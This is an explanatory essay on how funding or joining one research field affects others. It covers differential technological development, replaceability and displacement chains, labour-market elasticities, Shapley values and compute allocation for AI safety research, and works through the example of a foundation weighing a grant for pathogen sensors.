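# Does speeding up one field of research slow or speed others? Judging the net effect before acting

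## The question and the ideas it rests on

People who fund science, or who choose a career in it, often want one particular field to move faster. A push is anything they do on purpose to speed up that field, called the target field, such as making a grant, offering a prize, changing jobs or publishing a result. A push usually affects other fields too. The researchers it attracts leave other work, the money could have been spent elsewhere, and results from one laboratory often help people in another. The net effect of a push is the sum of its effects on all fields, each weighted by how good or bad faster progress there would be.

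Suppose a foundation can pay for 100 research posts in a protective technology, such as sensors that detect new pathogens in the air of hospitals and airports. The posts would probably speed up work on sensors, but before committing the money, the foundation's staff want to know how other fields would be affected. Some of the recruits would otherwise have worked on vaccines, others on advertising software. The techniques they develop for identifying pathogens quickly could also help vaccine laboratories, or people who want to cause harm.

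### Why the order of inventions matters

The case for choosing sensors rests on differential technological development, the strategy of speeding up protective technologies and slowing dangerous ones so that protection arrives first. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term in a 2002 paper on existential risks, which are threats to humanity's survival or long-term prospects. Nielsen's *Notes on Differential Technological Development* (2024) reprints nearly all of Bostrom's passage on it, with a commentary. Bostrom thought that in a world of many independent powers and limited surveillance, it was probably impossible to stop people from developing a feasible technology with large commercial potential. But people can still influence how fast each technology develops and, potentially, the order in which technologies arrive. In biotechnology, he wanted vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective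 gear, sensors and diagnostics early, and biological weapons as late as possible.

Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* turned the premise into the technological completion conjecture. As given in *Differential technological development*, a compilation of extracts from Bostrom and others, the conjecture is that people will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide, so long as scientific and technological effort does not effectively cease. The conjecture sets no date for this. Some people infer from it that steering research is futile. Bostrom replies that it also matters when a technology "is developed, by whom, and in what context".

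An example with invented dates shows how much timing can still matter. Suppose that without any push, a dangerous technology, a cheap kit for engineering pathogens, would arrive in year 20 and good sensors in year 25, leaving the world exposed for five years. If a push brings the sensors forward to year 18, the exposed period disappears, although both technologies exist by year 25 with or without the push, as the conjecture predicts. But if the work on sensors also yields techniques that bring the kit forward to year 12, the world is exposed for six years and the push has done harm. If the push instead makes everything arrive five years sooner, the world is still exposed for five years, only earlier.

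Paul Christiano, who wrote several of the early essays on these questions, gives a reason to care less about speeding up all progress uniformly than about the order in which advances arrive. In a passage that *Differential technological development* quotes, he imagines replacing the world of 1800 with the world of 1900. The nineteenth century would be a lot more fun, and in the long run the same things would happen 100 years sooner. Since material progress must eventually reach physical limits, distant descendants would end up about as well off either way. But acceleration can also affect the long run. *Speeding up development*, a short reference entry, takes from Beckstead (2013) the distinction between speeding up development and changing its trajectory, and adds that speeding it up can change the trajectory, since faster economic growth might itself raise or lower existential risk.

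Nielsen has two objections to Bostrom's scheme that matter to a funder. The first is that Bostrom dismisses bans too quickly. A lock is worth having even though it will not stop a determined burglar, and opponents of nuclear power seem to have stopped or long delayed certain reactor technologies by making them expensive to develop. If Nielsen is right, "eventually" in the completion conjecture can mean a very long time, and slowing a field can achieve more than the conjecture seems to imply.

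His other objection is that it is often hard to tell which technologies are protective. Many analysts argued that Ronald Reagan's "Star Wars" programme, an apparently defensive shield against long-range missiles, would make an American first strike more likely. Even vaccines, which Nielsen regards as clearly protective on balance, could help an attacker who immunised his own side first. Bostrom's 2002 paper listed superintelligence, an intellect far beyond the best human minds, among the technologies most worth promoting, partly because it would shorten the dangerous period in nanotechnology. Nielsen suspects that few people would classify it that way now, and wonders how far such classifications depend on whichever danger people are discussing. He recommends that independent assessors from different backgrounds regularly re-evaluate them. The foundation should therefore expect to revisit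 any judgement that sensors are protective.

A post for the research group Convergence Analysis tentatively advises that advancing protective work is often better than holding back dangerous work, because people like funding and open knowledge and will resist attempts to restrict them. Most funders already take this approach, since their job is to give money. But a funder who only accelerates research needs to be fairly sure which research the money is speeding up.

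### From one job to a whole field

The question of what would have happened anyway came into this discussion from careers advice. Replaceability is the degree to which someone else would have done the same work if you had not. 80,000 Hours, an organisation that advises people on careers with social impact, made it one of its key ideas when it started in 2012. Its standard example was a surgeon who performs 100 life-saving operations. If she had turned the post down, another surgeon would probably have taken it and saved many of the same people. Her true effect is the difference between what happens with her in the post and the counterfactual, which is what would have happened without her. 80,000 Hours' *What does economics tell us about replaceability?* defines the idea as the difference in outcomes between taking a job and not taking it.

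People soon used the idea to argue about giving. If other people would mostly have done your job anyway, while hardly anyone else would have donated a third of your salary, a well-paid career with large donations starts to look better than direct work. People also used the idea as a partial defence of taking harmful jobs. 80,000 Hours later retreated from the simple version and apologised for it in *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)*. The argument shows that your true effect is smaller than it looks, but not how much smaller, so the harm you do in a harmful job may still be large. If you turn a job down, the employer may find nobody else at that salary, or only somebody worse. Some employers also have no fixed number of posts. *Replaceability arguments are overblown* gives the example of the trading firm Jane Street, which hires every qualified person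 it can find, so a new recruit there displaces no one.

When a recruit does displace someone, that person works elsewhere instead, so one hire can affect many jobs. *Replaceability with differing priorities* calls this a displacement chain, in which you take the post A would have had, A takes the one C would have had, and so on. Christiano (2013), in the blog post *Replaceability*, follows the chain through the whole labour market. One more person willing to do a job slightly lowers its wage and slightly increases the amount of that work done. The size of these changes depends on elasticity, the percentage change in a quantity, such as the number of people employed, for a one per cent change in price or pay. Christiano supposed that in most industries people move readily to better-paid work elsewhere, so an extra entrant adds little to the total work done in that industry. Most of the effect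 would then occur in other industries, wherever the market, a government or a philanthropist pays most for one more worker. He offered this as a sketch and said he was unsure the later steps were reasonable.

In rough notes, Christiano (2013) gives a small model for choosing between working on a project and paying others to do so. You create value V by working on project X. You could instead earn a salary S in an unrelated job and use it to hire Alice, who creates value V′ on the project and costs S′, roughly what her present employer pays her. Under the model, leaving the project and donating is better if V′/S′ is greater than V/S. Suppose your own research is worth 10 units a year, the outside job pays $200,000, and Alice produces 6 units for $100,000. Your salary would hire two people like Alice, who would produce 12 units between them, so donating is better. (Christiano doubted that such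 bargains are common, because anyone as able as you could probably earn as much as you.) The inequality leaves out the work Alice would have done in her old job. That is a reasonable simplification for a single hire from an unrelated line of work. But a foundation that fills 100 posts takes people out of 100 old jobs, and if many of those were in vaccine research, the omission could change which option is better.

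*Contributing to tech progress* (Christiano, 2013), posted on the blog *Rational Altruist* on 26 May, four months after Christiano's post on jobs, considers how a philanthropist might speed up technology by supporting companies, subsidising corporate or academic research, or offering prizes. Christiano suggests that such work may be among the most efficient ways to make the world richer, but warns, "I don't yet know much quantitative justification, so this impression could easily be wrong." He describes three effects that complicate the assumption that more funding simply produces more progress.

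One idea is substitution through the price of inputs. A hundred new posts in sensor research increase the demand for people who know microbiology and optics. Their pay rises, and laboratories in other fields, whose budgets have not grown, hire fewer of them. The loss in those fields offsets part of the gain in sensor research.

Depletion happens inside the target field. Researchers tend to choose the most attractive problems early. Once the foundation's recruits have solved those, the remaining problems look less attractive, and scientists who would otherwise have entered the field stay away. The foundation has then partly paid for work that would have been done without it.

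Positive feedback has the opposite effect. The recruits may solve a problem that was slowing everyone down, or they may make the field more visible and prestigious, so that others join at their own expense. Economists call this extra effort crowding in.

The balance among the three effects varies, so a funder has to estimate it case by case. Even the pace of depletion is in dispute. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues reported in 2020 that productivity in sectors from agriculture to computing had kept growing at its old rate while the number of researchers rose sharply, which suggests that each researcher now achieves less. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren’t Getting Harder to Find* challenges that reading. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* models similar opposing effects within a single field, where better AI systems speed up AI research while the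 easy improvements run out.

Christiano later made a comparison between fields a condition of funding. His call for proposals, *AI alignment topics*, offers money for research that "advances AI alignment more than it advances AI in general", where alignment means building AI systems that robustly advance human interests. A project that helped alignment would not qualify if it helped the rest of AI just as much. This condition is stricter than most funders set, though it compares only the effects on alignment and on AI in general.

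### Five channels, and what a single measure misses

A push can reach other fields through five channels, and the foundation needs at least a rough estimate for each.

The first is inputs, meaning the people, money and equipment that the push takes from other work. This loss is called displacement, or crowding out. It does little harm if the recruits come from advertising, but a good deal if they come from vaccine research.

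Rewards are what researchers and companies can gain by working in a field, and progress in a neighboring field can change them. Good sensors give early warning, which makes a fast vaccine more valuable, so they might draw investment into vaccines. They might also ruin the market for slower laboratory tests, and with it the research that sales of those tests fund.

Knowledge also moves between fields. Economists call it a spillover when results or tools from one field speed up another. A cheaper way of reading genetic material from air samples would help hospitals and ecologists, and perhaps someone designing a pathogen.

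If others would have built the same sensors three years later, the foundation has made them available three years earlier. That may matter a great deal in a dangerous period and very little in a quiet one. The field may also slow down afterwards, once its easiest problems have been solved.

The last channel is people changing their behaviour when they see the progress. A hospital with sensors may spend less on ventilation. A virology laboratory may take on riskier experiments because it expects to notice a leak. A rival government may start its own programme.

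The whole sum can be set out in one line:

net effect = w₁Δ₁ + w₂Δ₂ + w₃Δ₃ + …

Each Δ is the change in one field's progress compared with what would have happened without the push, and each w is the value of faster progress in that field, negative if the field is dangerous. Nielsen's doubts about labels concern the sign of w. A count of papers, patents or researchers in the target field is evidence about only the Δ for sensors, and it overstates that Δ if it includes work that would have appeared anyway. The count also doesn't show whether the 100 recruits came from advertising or from vaccine research.

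The problem gets worse when the foundation uses the count to choose between proposals. A vaccine researcher can start useful work on sensors within weeks, while an engineer from advertising may need a year or two of retraining. A programme that recruits from vaccines will therefore show faster growth in sensor papers, and a foundation that rewards such growth will tend to pick the programme that does the most damage to a neighbouring protective field. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking what it stood for once people select or act on it. "Goodhart-style" fairly describes this measurement problem, but it is not an established name for the whole question of how a push in one field affects the others. The nearest established literature is probably the economics of directed technical change, which a commenter on Convergence Analysis's post recommends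 and which has mostly dealt with how new technologies affect wage inequality.

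## Working out what would happen without the push

Each Δ in the net effect is the difference between what happens with the push and what would happen without it (the baseline). The foundation will see only one of these outcomes. Before deciding, the staff should write down the baseline, including who else would do the work, when, how well, and what those people would do instead if the foundation got there first.

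This baseline for the sensor grant uses invented numbers. A hundred researchers already work on air sensors. Each does one unit of work a year, and a good sensor needs another 1,000 units. The foundation would add 100 equally productive researchers for five years. If it does nothing, a health ministry will fund 50 researchers from the start of year 4, but it recruits less well, so each will do only 0.8 units a year. If the foundation goes ahead, the ministry will spend that money on hospital ventilation.

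With the grant, the field produces 200 units a year and finishes at the end of year 5. Without it, the field produces 100 units a year for three years and then 140, which takes it to 1,000 at the end of year 8. So the push brings the sensor forward by three years. (This assumes that twice as many researchers work twice as fast, which is generous.)

The ministry's plans are the least certain part of the estimate. If it would never have acted, the existing researchers would have needed ten years, and the grant would save five years instead of three. 80,000 Hours advises job-seekers to ask an employer what it would do if it couldn't hire them, and a funder can ask a ministry a similar question. Officials may understate their plans if they want someone else to pay, so the staff should also check budgets. In this example, the ministry has already set the money aside, so the staff can use three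 years as the working figure.

The net effect also depends on what the other funder does with its money. Sempere (2019), in *Shapley values*, gives a hypothetical case in which the Against Malaria Foundation spends $1 million on bed nets. If it hadn't, Britain's aid department would have spent $500,000 on the same nets. The department now spends that money on something half as valuable, so the charity's effect is $1,000,000 − $500,000 + $250,000, or $750,000. A commitment can also attract money. If the charity's $1 million instead draws in $400,000 that the Gates Foundation would have spent on something half as good, the effect is $1.2 million.

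### Three ways to count the same grant

80,000 Hours credits the philosopher William MacAskill, one of its founders, with distinguishing a "simple view", "simplistic replaceability" and "correct replaceability". Its article explains only correct replaceability, which means comparing everything that happens with and without the decision, including in other jobs it affects. On the simple view you presumably count everything you do, while under simplistic replaceability you count nothing, because somebody else would have done it.

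To put the grant through all three, the staff also need a figure for displacement. Let them guess for now that a fifth of any new recruits to sensors would otherwise work on vaccines. The foundation's posts then cost vaccine research 20 people for five years, or 100 researcher-years. On the simple view, the grant produces a sensor and costs 100 researcher-years of vaccine work. Under simplistic replaceability it does neither. The full comparison looks like this:

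| | With the grant | Without it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good sensor ready | End of year 5 | End of year 8 | Three years sooner |
| Vaccine work lost to new sensor posts, years 1–8 | 100 researcher-years | 50 researcher-years | 50 more lost |
| Ministry's money | Ventilation | Sensors | Extra ventilation |

Even without the foundation, the ministry would have taken ten people from vaccine laboratories for five years, which gives the 50 person-years in the middle column. Half of the displacement would therefore have happened anyway.

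MacAskill (2013), in *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*, uses a shorter comparison. A charity doctor saves ten lives a week and her replacement would have saved nine, so she makes a difference of one. MacAskill concedes in a footnote that replacement can be considerably more complicated. One complication is that the replacement has to come from somewhere. Todd (2012), in *Which ethical careers make a difference?*, a thesis by another founder of 80,000 Hours, objects that the one-step comparison ignores the rest of the displacement chain, and develops an analysis that considers every step. In the foundation's case, the ministry's move into ventilation might lead a hospital charity to leave that field. Nobody can trace such a chain to the end, so it is sensible to stop where the next link could no longer change the decision.

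Simplistic replaceability once had defenders. *Just what is making a difference*, an early 80,000 Hours post, argued that conventional ethical careers are so competitive that the next applicant would be nearly as good, so the difference most people would make is "almost zero". The organisation now labels the post out of date. The post also contains a good counterexample to the idea that replaceable actions make no difference. Someone at a car accident pushes the paramedics aside and saves their mother's life but injures her spine, when the paramedics would have saved her unharmed. The rescuer is replaceable and has still made things worse. A foundation could also make things worse if its sensor programme caused a ministry to cancel a better one.

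By 2015, 80,000 Hours had seen people misuse the idea in two ways. Some took harmful jobs and ignored the harm, while others passed over jobs at effective charities because somebody else would fill them. Both groups were in effect discounting their impact by 100 per cent. If the right discount is 50 per cent, 80,000 Hours pointed out, "50% of a lot of harm is still a lot of harm", and half of a large benefit is still large. The discount may be smaller still, since employers often say they find it hard to hire, and anyone who misses out on a job can do useful work elsewhere. The organisation regretted correcting itself so late, and worried that it had put people off valuable jobs, including its own.

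These arguments have some support from employers' testimony, but they don't establish a typical discount. They also apply unevenly to grants. A research post can stay empty just as a charity post can, and how far one more recruit enlarges a field depends on the elasticities of supply and demand. But a foundation also has to ask whether other funders are interested, because the simple view may be nearly right in a field that nobody else supports and can be badly wrong in a fashionable one.

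### The futility argument and its mirror image

People in research policy reason in much the same way about whole technologies. A policymaker may propose to cut funding for a field because she fears what it may lead to. Bostrom describes the reply she can expect in a passage from *Superintelligence* that *Differential technological development* reprints. According to this argument, cutting the budget prevents nothing, because somebody will develop the technology if it is feasible, whatever she thinks of the risks, and the more power it promises, the surer we can be that somebody will want it.

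Bostrom notices that when a policymaker proposes to *increase* research funding, people almost never object that researchers elsewhere would do the work anyway, though the argument would work as well against an increase as against a cut. He imagines scientists pleading for cuts because "Researchers in other countries will surely pick up the slack." He suggests self-interest as one explanation, since scientists tend to welcome any argument for larger budgets.

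Bostrom's other explanation for the double standard is more defensible. Suppose a technology brings a small benefit B to the country that develops it and a larger harm H to the world as a whole. If H will arrive whatever the country does, even a largely altruistic government might decide to develop the technology to get B. Bostrom imagines a scientist who is glad to have won the grant to build a device that will destroy the world. The double standard makes sense here because the country gets B only if it does the work itself, but this assumes that H would be just as large and arrive just as soon if the country stayed out.

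The foundation can turn this into a consistency test. If b and h are the benefits and harms in the world with the push, and b₀ and h₀ are those in the world without it, then the push is responsible for b − b₀ and h − h₀. Both b₀ and h₀ have to come from the same baseline, so anyone who discounts the harms of a push because others would have acted must also subtract the benefits those others would have produced.

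Suppose the foundation's researchers publish methods that would also help someone build the pathogen kit. Without the grant, the ministry's researchers would have published the same methods by year 8, but they would also have finished the sensor by then, so the grant brings both forward by three years. A member of staff who dismisses the risk from the methods because they would have been published anyway can't also credit the grant with the whole sensor.

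The two discounts can differ. If the ministry would have kept its methods secret, then without the grant there would be a sensor in year 8 and no publication. The foundation is then responsible for the sensor arriving three years earlier and for all the harm from publishing. These unequal discounts pass the test because a fact about the ministry explains the difference. If staff can't name such a fact, they are probably discounting whichever side they find inconvenient.

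MacAskill applies this reasoning to harms as well as benefits. He discounts the lives a charity doctor saves, and also the carbon dioxide from an altruist's job at a petrochemical company, because a replacement would probably cause at least as much. Whether it is right to take part is a separate question. 80,000 Hours notes that under most non-consequentialist moral theories, it is wrong to shoot someone even if a hitman is about to do so anyway. MacAskill discusses a case by the philosopher Bernard Williams in which George, who opposes chemical weapons, is offered a job making them and knows that a keener man will take it if he refuses. MacAskill grants that George's integrity gives him a strong reason to refuse, even though the weapons work would go faster without him.

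### What "anyway" leaves over

Even if somebody else would develop a technology anyway, our decision usually changes when it arrives. The futility argument is therefore wrong to conclude from that premise that our decision makes no difference. If the ministry would finish in year 8, our decision affects whether there is a sensor in years 6, 7 and 8, and after that there is one either way.

If a dangerous new pathogen has a 2 per cent chance of appearing in any year, there is roughly a 6 per cent chance that at least one appears during the three years when a sensor exists only because of the grant. Having the sensor by then would be a large benefit if the outbreak could kill millions, whereas getting a slightly better office air monitor three years sooner would hardly matter. Harm can also come sooner, because bringing the pathogen kit forward by three years gives attackers three more years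 to use it.

A push has no effect only if someone else would have delivered the same thing, equally well, at the same time. That can happen when two funders compete to support the same finished proposal. More often, the work would have come later without the push, and people disagree about how much later. Part of the dispute over reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a way of training language models on people's judgements of their answers, is about how soon others would have developed it.

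A push can also have effects that last after the field would have caught up without it. Suppose the foundation insists on an open sensor design and hospitals build their systems around it, whereas the ministry would have bought a patented one. Sensors would exist in year 20 either way, but poor countries could make their own only with the open design. The number of years gained doesn't include this effect, so the baseline should also record who would have owned the result and on what terms.

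### When everyone is replaceable

So far the foundation has treated other people's plans as given, which becomes a problem when those people are doing the same calculation. Sempere imagines ten people who each replicate GPT-2, a text-generating model from OpenAI, and make it freely available. The first release does all the damage, which he puts at 10 million units. Each person can correctly say that the other nine would have done it anyway, so their individual effects add up to zero even though the total damage is 10 million units.

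A group counterfactual is what would have happened if none of the ten had acted. In this case, there would have been no damage. One person still can't prevent the damage alone, so if the other nine are strangers who will go ahead regardless, the right estimate of what that person achieves by abstaining is zero. But if the ten talk to each other, or all follow the same adviser, the group figure measures how much damage they could prevent by all abstaining.

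Benefits raise the same difficulty. If a foundation, a ministry and a company all support a test site for sensors that is worth 90 units, each supporter's individual counterfactual is what the world would lose if that supporter dropped out and the other two stayed.

| What the site needs | Individual counterfactuals | Their sum | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money from all three | 90, 90, 90 | 270 | 30, 30, 30 |
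| Money from any one | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 30, 30, 30 |
| The foundation and either of the others | 90, 0, 0 | 90 | 60, 15, 15 |

The site is worth 90 in every row, but the individual figures add up to 270 in one case and 0 in another. If three annual reports each claimed 90, a reader would think the funders had achieved three times as much as they had.

The Shapley value, a concept from cooperative game theory, avoids this. Imagine that the funders join one at a time, and note how much each adds on arrival. Do this for every possible order and take the average:

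Shapley value of funder i = average over all orders of [v(earlier arrivals and i) − v(earlier arrivals)]

where v is what a given set of funders can achieve. Three funders can arrive in six orders. In the bottom row of the table, the foundation adds 90 whenever someone has arrived before it, which happens in four of the six, so its value is 60. The ministry adds 90 only when it comes second, straight after the foundation. That is one order in six, which gives it 15, and the same goes for the company. The three values add up to 90, as Shapley values always add up to the total.

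Sempere gets the same split for a job with two equally qualified applicants who would otherwise be idle. The employer receives two thirds of the credit, or three quarters if there are three applicants. He infers that much of the credit for a job belongs to whoever created it, which would be good news for a foundation that pays for new posts.

He goes further and recommends that people choose whatever gives them the highest Shapley value for their money. Sometimes this works well. Suppose that each of the three funders the site needs could instead run its own project worth 40. A funder who assumes that the others will stay compares 90 with 40 and stays too, so the world gets 90. If all three compared Shapley values instead, 30 against 40, they would leave, and the world would get 120.

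But suppose the ministry and the company have already paid and can't get their money back. A foundation that still compares 30 with 40 will decline to take part, and the world will get 40 instead of 90. Payments that nobody can undo belong in the baseline, and once the foundation includes them, its own contribution is worth 90 again. Shapley values also depend on how one counts the participants. In another of Sempere's examples, a charity sends reminders that lead 500,000 more people in an Indian state to get vaccinated. For the same work, its share is 250,000 if the government counts as one participant and about 45,000 if it counts as ten necessary agencies.

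Shapley values are therefore better suited to dividing credit than to choosing grants. When other people's decisions are settled, the full comparison of two worlds is the right tool. While those decisions are still open, the funders do better to compare joint plans, because neither the zeros nor the 30s in the table show which plan is best. If any one of them could pay for the test site, the best plan is for one to do so while the other two run their own projects, for a total of 170.

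The foundation and the ministry can do the same with the sensor grant. If both paid for sensor research, the field would produce 200 units a year for three years and 240 a year after that, finishing about four months before the end of year 5. The foundation should pay for the sensors and the ministry for the ventilation, unless those four months are worth more than the ventilation the ministry's money would buy.

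## Estimating which researchers and money come from other fields

The foundation's staff have so far assumed that 100 funded posts put 100 more people to work on sensors, and have guessed that a fifth of the recruits would otherwise work on vaccines. The first figure is almost certainly too high, because some recruits will come from laboratories that already build sensors, and those laboratories may not be able to replace them all. Simple labour economics gives a better estimate.

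### How many researchers a funded post adds

80,000 Hours asked a narrow version of this question for people choosing careers. If one more person offers to do a certain kind of job, how many more jobs of that kind will there be? In a competitive market with many employers and many similar workers, the answer is between zero and one. 80,000 Hours explains this with diagrams, but a little algebra also shows it.

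Suppose N people work on sensors at the going rate of pay. The elasticity of demand, D, is the percentage by which employers increase the number of posts when pay falls by 1 per cent. The elasticity of supply, S, is the percentage of researchers who leave for other work when pay falls by 1 per cent. When pay rises by 1 per cent, employers cut posts by D per cent, and people coming in from other work increase the number of researchers by S per cent.

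Now one more researcher enters the field. At the old rate of pay there is one person too many, so pay falls by a small fraction p. Employers create D × p × N extra posts, and S × p × N researchers leave. Pay settles when these two changes together make room for the newcomer:

DpN + SpN = 1, so pN = 1/(D + S)

Employment in the field has risen by DpN, which is D/(D + S), and S/(D + S) of a researcher has gone elsewhere.

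If the foundation instead pays for one more post, one post goes unfilled at the old pay rate, so pay rises by p. Then S × p × N people join from outside, and other employers in the field give up D × p × N posts. The equation is the same, but employment rises by S/(S + D).

Suppose D is 1 and S is 3. A D of 1 describes laboratories with fixed salary budgets, which can afford roughly 1 per cent fewer people when pay rises by 1 per cent. The value for S is a guess. One entrant then adds 0.25 of a post and sends 0.75 of a researcher elsewhere, while money for 100 posts adds 75 researchers to the field. The foundation fills all 100 posts, but other sensor laboratories lose 25 researchers to it and don't replace them.

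Most employers won't react to a single extra applicant. But if a thousand extra applicants would lead them to create 250 posts, each applicant creates a quarter of a post on average, as 80,000 Hours argues.

| S, when D = 1 | Posts one entrant adds | Researchers that 100 funded posts add | Posts other sensor laboratories lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 33 | 67 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 50 | 50 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 75 | 25 |
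| 9 | 0.10 | 90 | 10 |

Joining a field has the most effect where few people move in or out. 80,000 Hours suggests charities as an example, because people who want charity work tend to stay when pay falls, and banking as the opposite case. Funding has the most effect where people move easily, but every researcher it adds to a field would otherwise have been doing something else. The sensor grant looks better with S = 9 than with S = 3, but it also takes 90 people from other work instead of 75.

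The formulas are exact only for very small changes, and doubling the demand for sensor researchers is a large one. On the straight-line calculation, pay rises by 25 per cent. If both elasticities stay constant as pay rises, the field gains 82 people when the foundation fills 100 posts whatever they cost, and 68 when it spends only what 100 posts would have cost before the pay rise. Since 75 lies between these results, it is a reasonable working figure.

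It also changes when the sensor is finished. With 175 researchers, the field has done 875 of its 1,000 units when the five-year grant ends. If it then returns to its former size, it finishes a quarter of the way through year 7. The ministry's 50 posts would also have drawn people from existing laboratories, so without the grant the field would finish around the middle of year 9. The grant therefore brings the sensor forward by about two and a quarter years, compared with the earlier estimate of three.

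### What the recruits would have done instead

Suppose the staff now interview likely applicants and find that hardly any would come from vaccines. For illustration, let the 100 recruits divide as follows:

| Where the loss ends up | Researchers |
|---|---|
| Other sensor laboratories | 25 |
| Work outside research | 30 |
| An unrelated field, advertising software | 25 |
| A riskier neighbouring field, making viruses spread more easily | 20 |

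The last three rows add up to the 75. Thirty people are new to research, so no other field of research loses them, though other employers may, such as a school that loses a chemistry teacher. Drawing away the 20 who would have worked on more transmissible viruses could be the most valuable effect of the grant, if their absence slows that work. The staff can put a value on each row once they have estimated the other channels.

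The table shows the losses that remain after laboratories replace the people who leave, so it may not match the recruits' last jobs. For example, 35 recruits might have come straight from the virus laboratories, which then replaced 15 of them with graduates who would otherwise have left research. The virus field would then have lost 20 people, and the 15 graduates would count among the 30 who are new to research. A foundation that counted only resignations would overstate how much it had slowed the risky field.

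A researcher who changes field should also count the effect on the field she leaves. Suppose she moves from vaccines to sensors, and S = 3 and D = 1 in both fields. Sensors gain only a quarter of a researcher, because she displaces other people. Pay in vaccines rises slightly, and newcomers replace three quarters of the loss, so the net effect is to move a quarter of a researcher from vaccines to sensors. But if she has a rare skill and her old laboratory can't replace her, vaccines lose a whole researcher and sensors still gain only a quarter. Sensor work would then have to be four times as valuable as vaccine work for the move to break even, unless the people she displaces do something useful.

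What displaced researchers do next depends partly on what they care about. Someone who works on sensors because they worry about pandemics may move to protective masks, while someone who likes the microbiology may go to a virus laboratory. Suppose a year of sensor work is worth 10 units, a year in the virus laboratory does 5 units of harm, and everyone the entrant displaces ends up in the virus laboratory. Her effect is then 0.25 × 10 − 0.75 × 5, or −1.25 units, even before she counts the job she left, so she does net harm although she has enlarged a protective field.

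People further along a displacement chain tend to have priorities closer to the average of the wider community. If one in ten people in that community puts pandemics first, an entrant who shares that view might value work at the end of a long chain at about a tenth of its full value. That discount is probably too large for the first link, since an applicant for a sensor job is likely to want similar work next. The discount still gives the foundation a reason to prefer posts that nobody else would have created, because more of their effect comes at the start of the chain, where the foundation chooses the work.

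The foundation's money also has an alternative use. If the staff had planned to fund 60 posts in vaccine research and cancelled them to pay for the sensor jobs, vaccine research would have 45 fewer researchers than otherwise, assuming the same elasticities, even if no vaccine researcher applied for a sensor job. In the example, the money would otherwise have stayed in the endowment.

### Where the labour-market model fails

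Probably nobody has measured S and D for air sensors, and estimates for better-studied jobs vary widely. 80,000 Hours cites work by Sullivan that put the elasticity of nurses' supply to a single hospital between 1.3 and 3.8, and a later study by Staiger and colleagues that put it at 0.1. With D = 1, 100 funded posts would add 79 people if S is 3.8, but only 9 if S is 0.1. Attracting people to a whole field should also be harder than attracting them to one employer, since a hospital can recruit from other hospitals nearby. The staff should run the calculation with a low and a high S, and treat 75 as one point in a wide range.

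The result also depends on how broadly a foundation defines the field. Investment bankers can move easily to other parts of finance, so supply to investment banking is more elastic than supply to finance as a whole. Likewise, a foundation will find a higher S and a larger gain if it defines its target as "air sensors" than if it defines it as "microbiology for public health", because the broader field already includes many of the recruits. The same people move in either case, but the narrow definition leaves out the loss to the areas they came from.

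Some labour markets never reach the balance that the algebra assumes. Britain has a nearly fixed number of training places for doctors and barristers each year, so one more good applicant adds almost no one to the profession. This cap doesn't limit doctors in the same way once they qualify, and 80,000 Hours thinks it reasonable to suppose that one more qualified doctor adds 0.5 or 0.6 of a job.

The effect of a funder's money depends on what the cap limits. If licences limit the number of people, extra money mostly raises their pay. If budgets limit the number of posts and qualified people are waiting for them at a fixed salary, as in some academic fields, a funded post can add nearly one researcher without taking one from any other sensor laboratory.

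Where specialists are rare and employers hire everyone who is good enough, as Jane Street does, the formula understates the value of an entrant and overstates the value of money. If only 40 people can design the optics for a good sensor and all of them already do, the foundation's optics posts will either stay empty or be filled by people from the laboratories it hopes to help.

Supply also becomes more responsive over time. In the first year the foundation can recruit only people who already have most of the skills, so S might be 0.5 and the grant would add 33 researchers instead of 75, mostly by hiring from other sensor laboratories. After several years more students will have trained for the field and S may reach 3. But a doctorate can take as long as the whole five-year grant, so to get the larger response the foundation would have to announce its plans early or promise to keep paying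 for longer.

Even a correct count of researchers is only a proxy for the work they do. In the model, all researchers are equally good, and employers can respond to a change in pay by changing researchers' hours as well as how many they employ.

### When AI agents do the research

AI laboratories no longer need recruits for part of their research. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) note in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that a company could run many copies of an automated researcher at once, as long as it has the computing capacity. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, had about 30,000 AI agents doing research and engineering on its main internal platform at any one time in August 2026, according to company figures reported by Soni in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*.

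Research done by AI agents can be cheap. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes a safety research project that Anthropic gave to nine agents. They closed 97 per cent of the performance gap set by the task in 800 hours of combined running time, and the compute cost about $18,000, or $22.50 an hour. Two human researchers closed 23 per cent in a week. This is Anthropic's own account of one task with a measurable goal, so it doesn't justify assuming the same ratio for safety research in general. But where agents can do the work, a funder who wants more of it needs chips that somebody else may have been using.

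Inside one company, displacement through compute can be complete, meaning that 100 more units for safety teams leave 100 fewer for the company's other work. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) quotes a filing in which Anthropic calls its compute "a single, fungible pool" that it divides among research, model development, customers and internal use. Anthropic buys most of this compute through multi-year commitments made well in advance, so the total for this year is nearly fixed. The supply to any one project is very elastic, because a chip can switch projects far faster than a virologist can retrain.

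The source of those units affects the result as much as it did for the sensor recruits. Gan models a laboratory that starts with 50 per cent of its compute in capability research, which makes AI systems more powerful, 5 per cent in safety research and 45 per cent in serving customers. If the extra compute for safety comes from serving customers, capability research continues at the same pace. If it comes from capability research, powerful systems arrive later, which gives safety researchers more time before each advance but also means that people live longer with each generation of models that is already dangerous.

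At one allocation that Gan examines, taking a unit of compute from capability research reduces the risk of catastrophe by 25 per cent more than taking it from customers. But this also delays the research, so customers wait longer for better models and for the chips that the research will eventually free up. If customers could use more than about 63.5 per cent of all compute once the research is finished, taking compute from them is the better choice for the same loss of service. These results depend on assumed risks and returns, so they are useful mainly for showing that a funder who moves compute into safety should ask which other use is shrinking.

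In the same model, halving capability research's share of compute delays its completion from month 18 to about month 22, because research speed rises only with the square root of compute and the company's stock of chips keeps growing. Doubling the safety share from 5 to 10 per cent speeds up safety learning by about a fifth. The net effect depends on changes in progress, which can be much smaller than changes in the number of chips or people.

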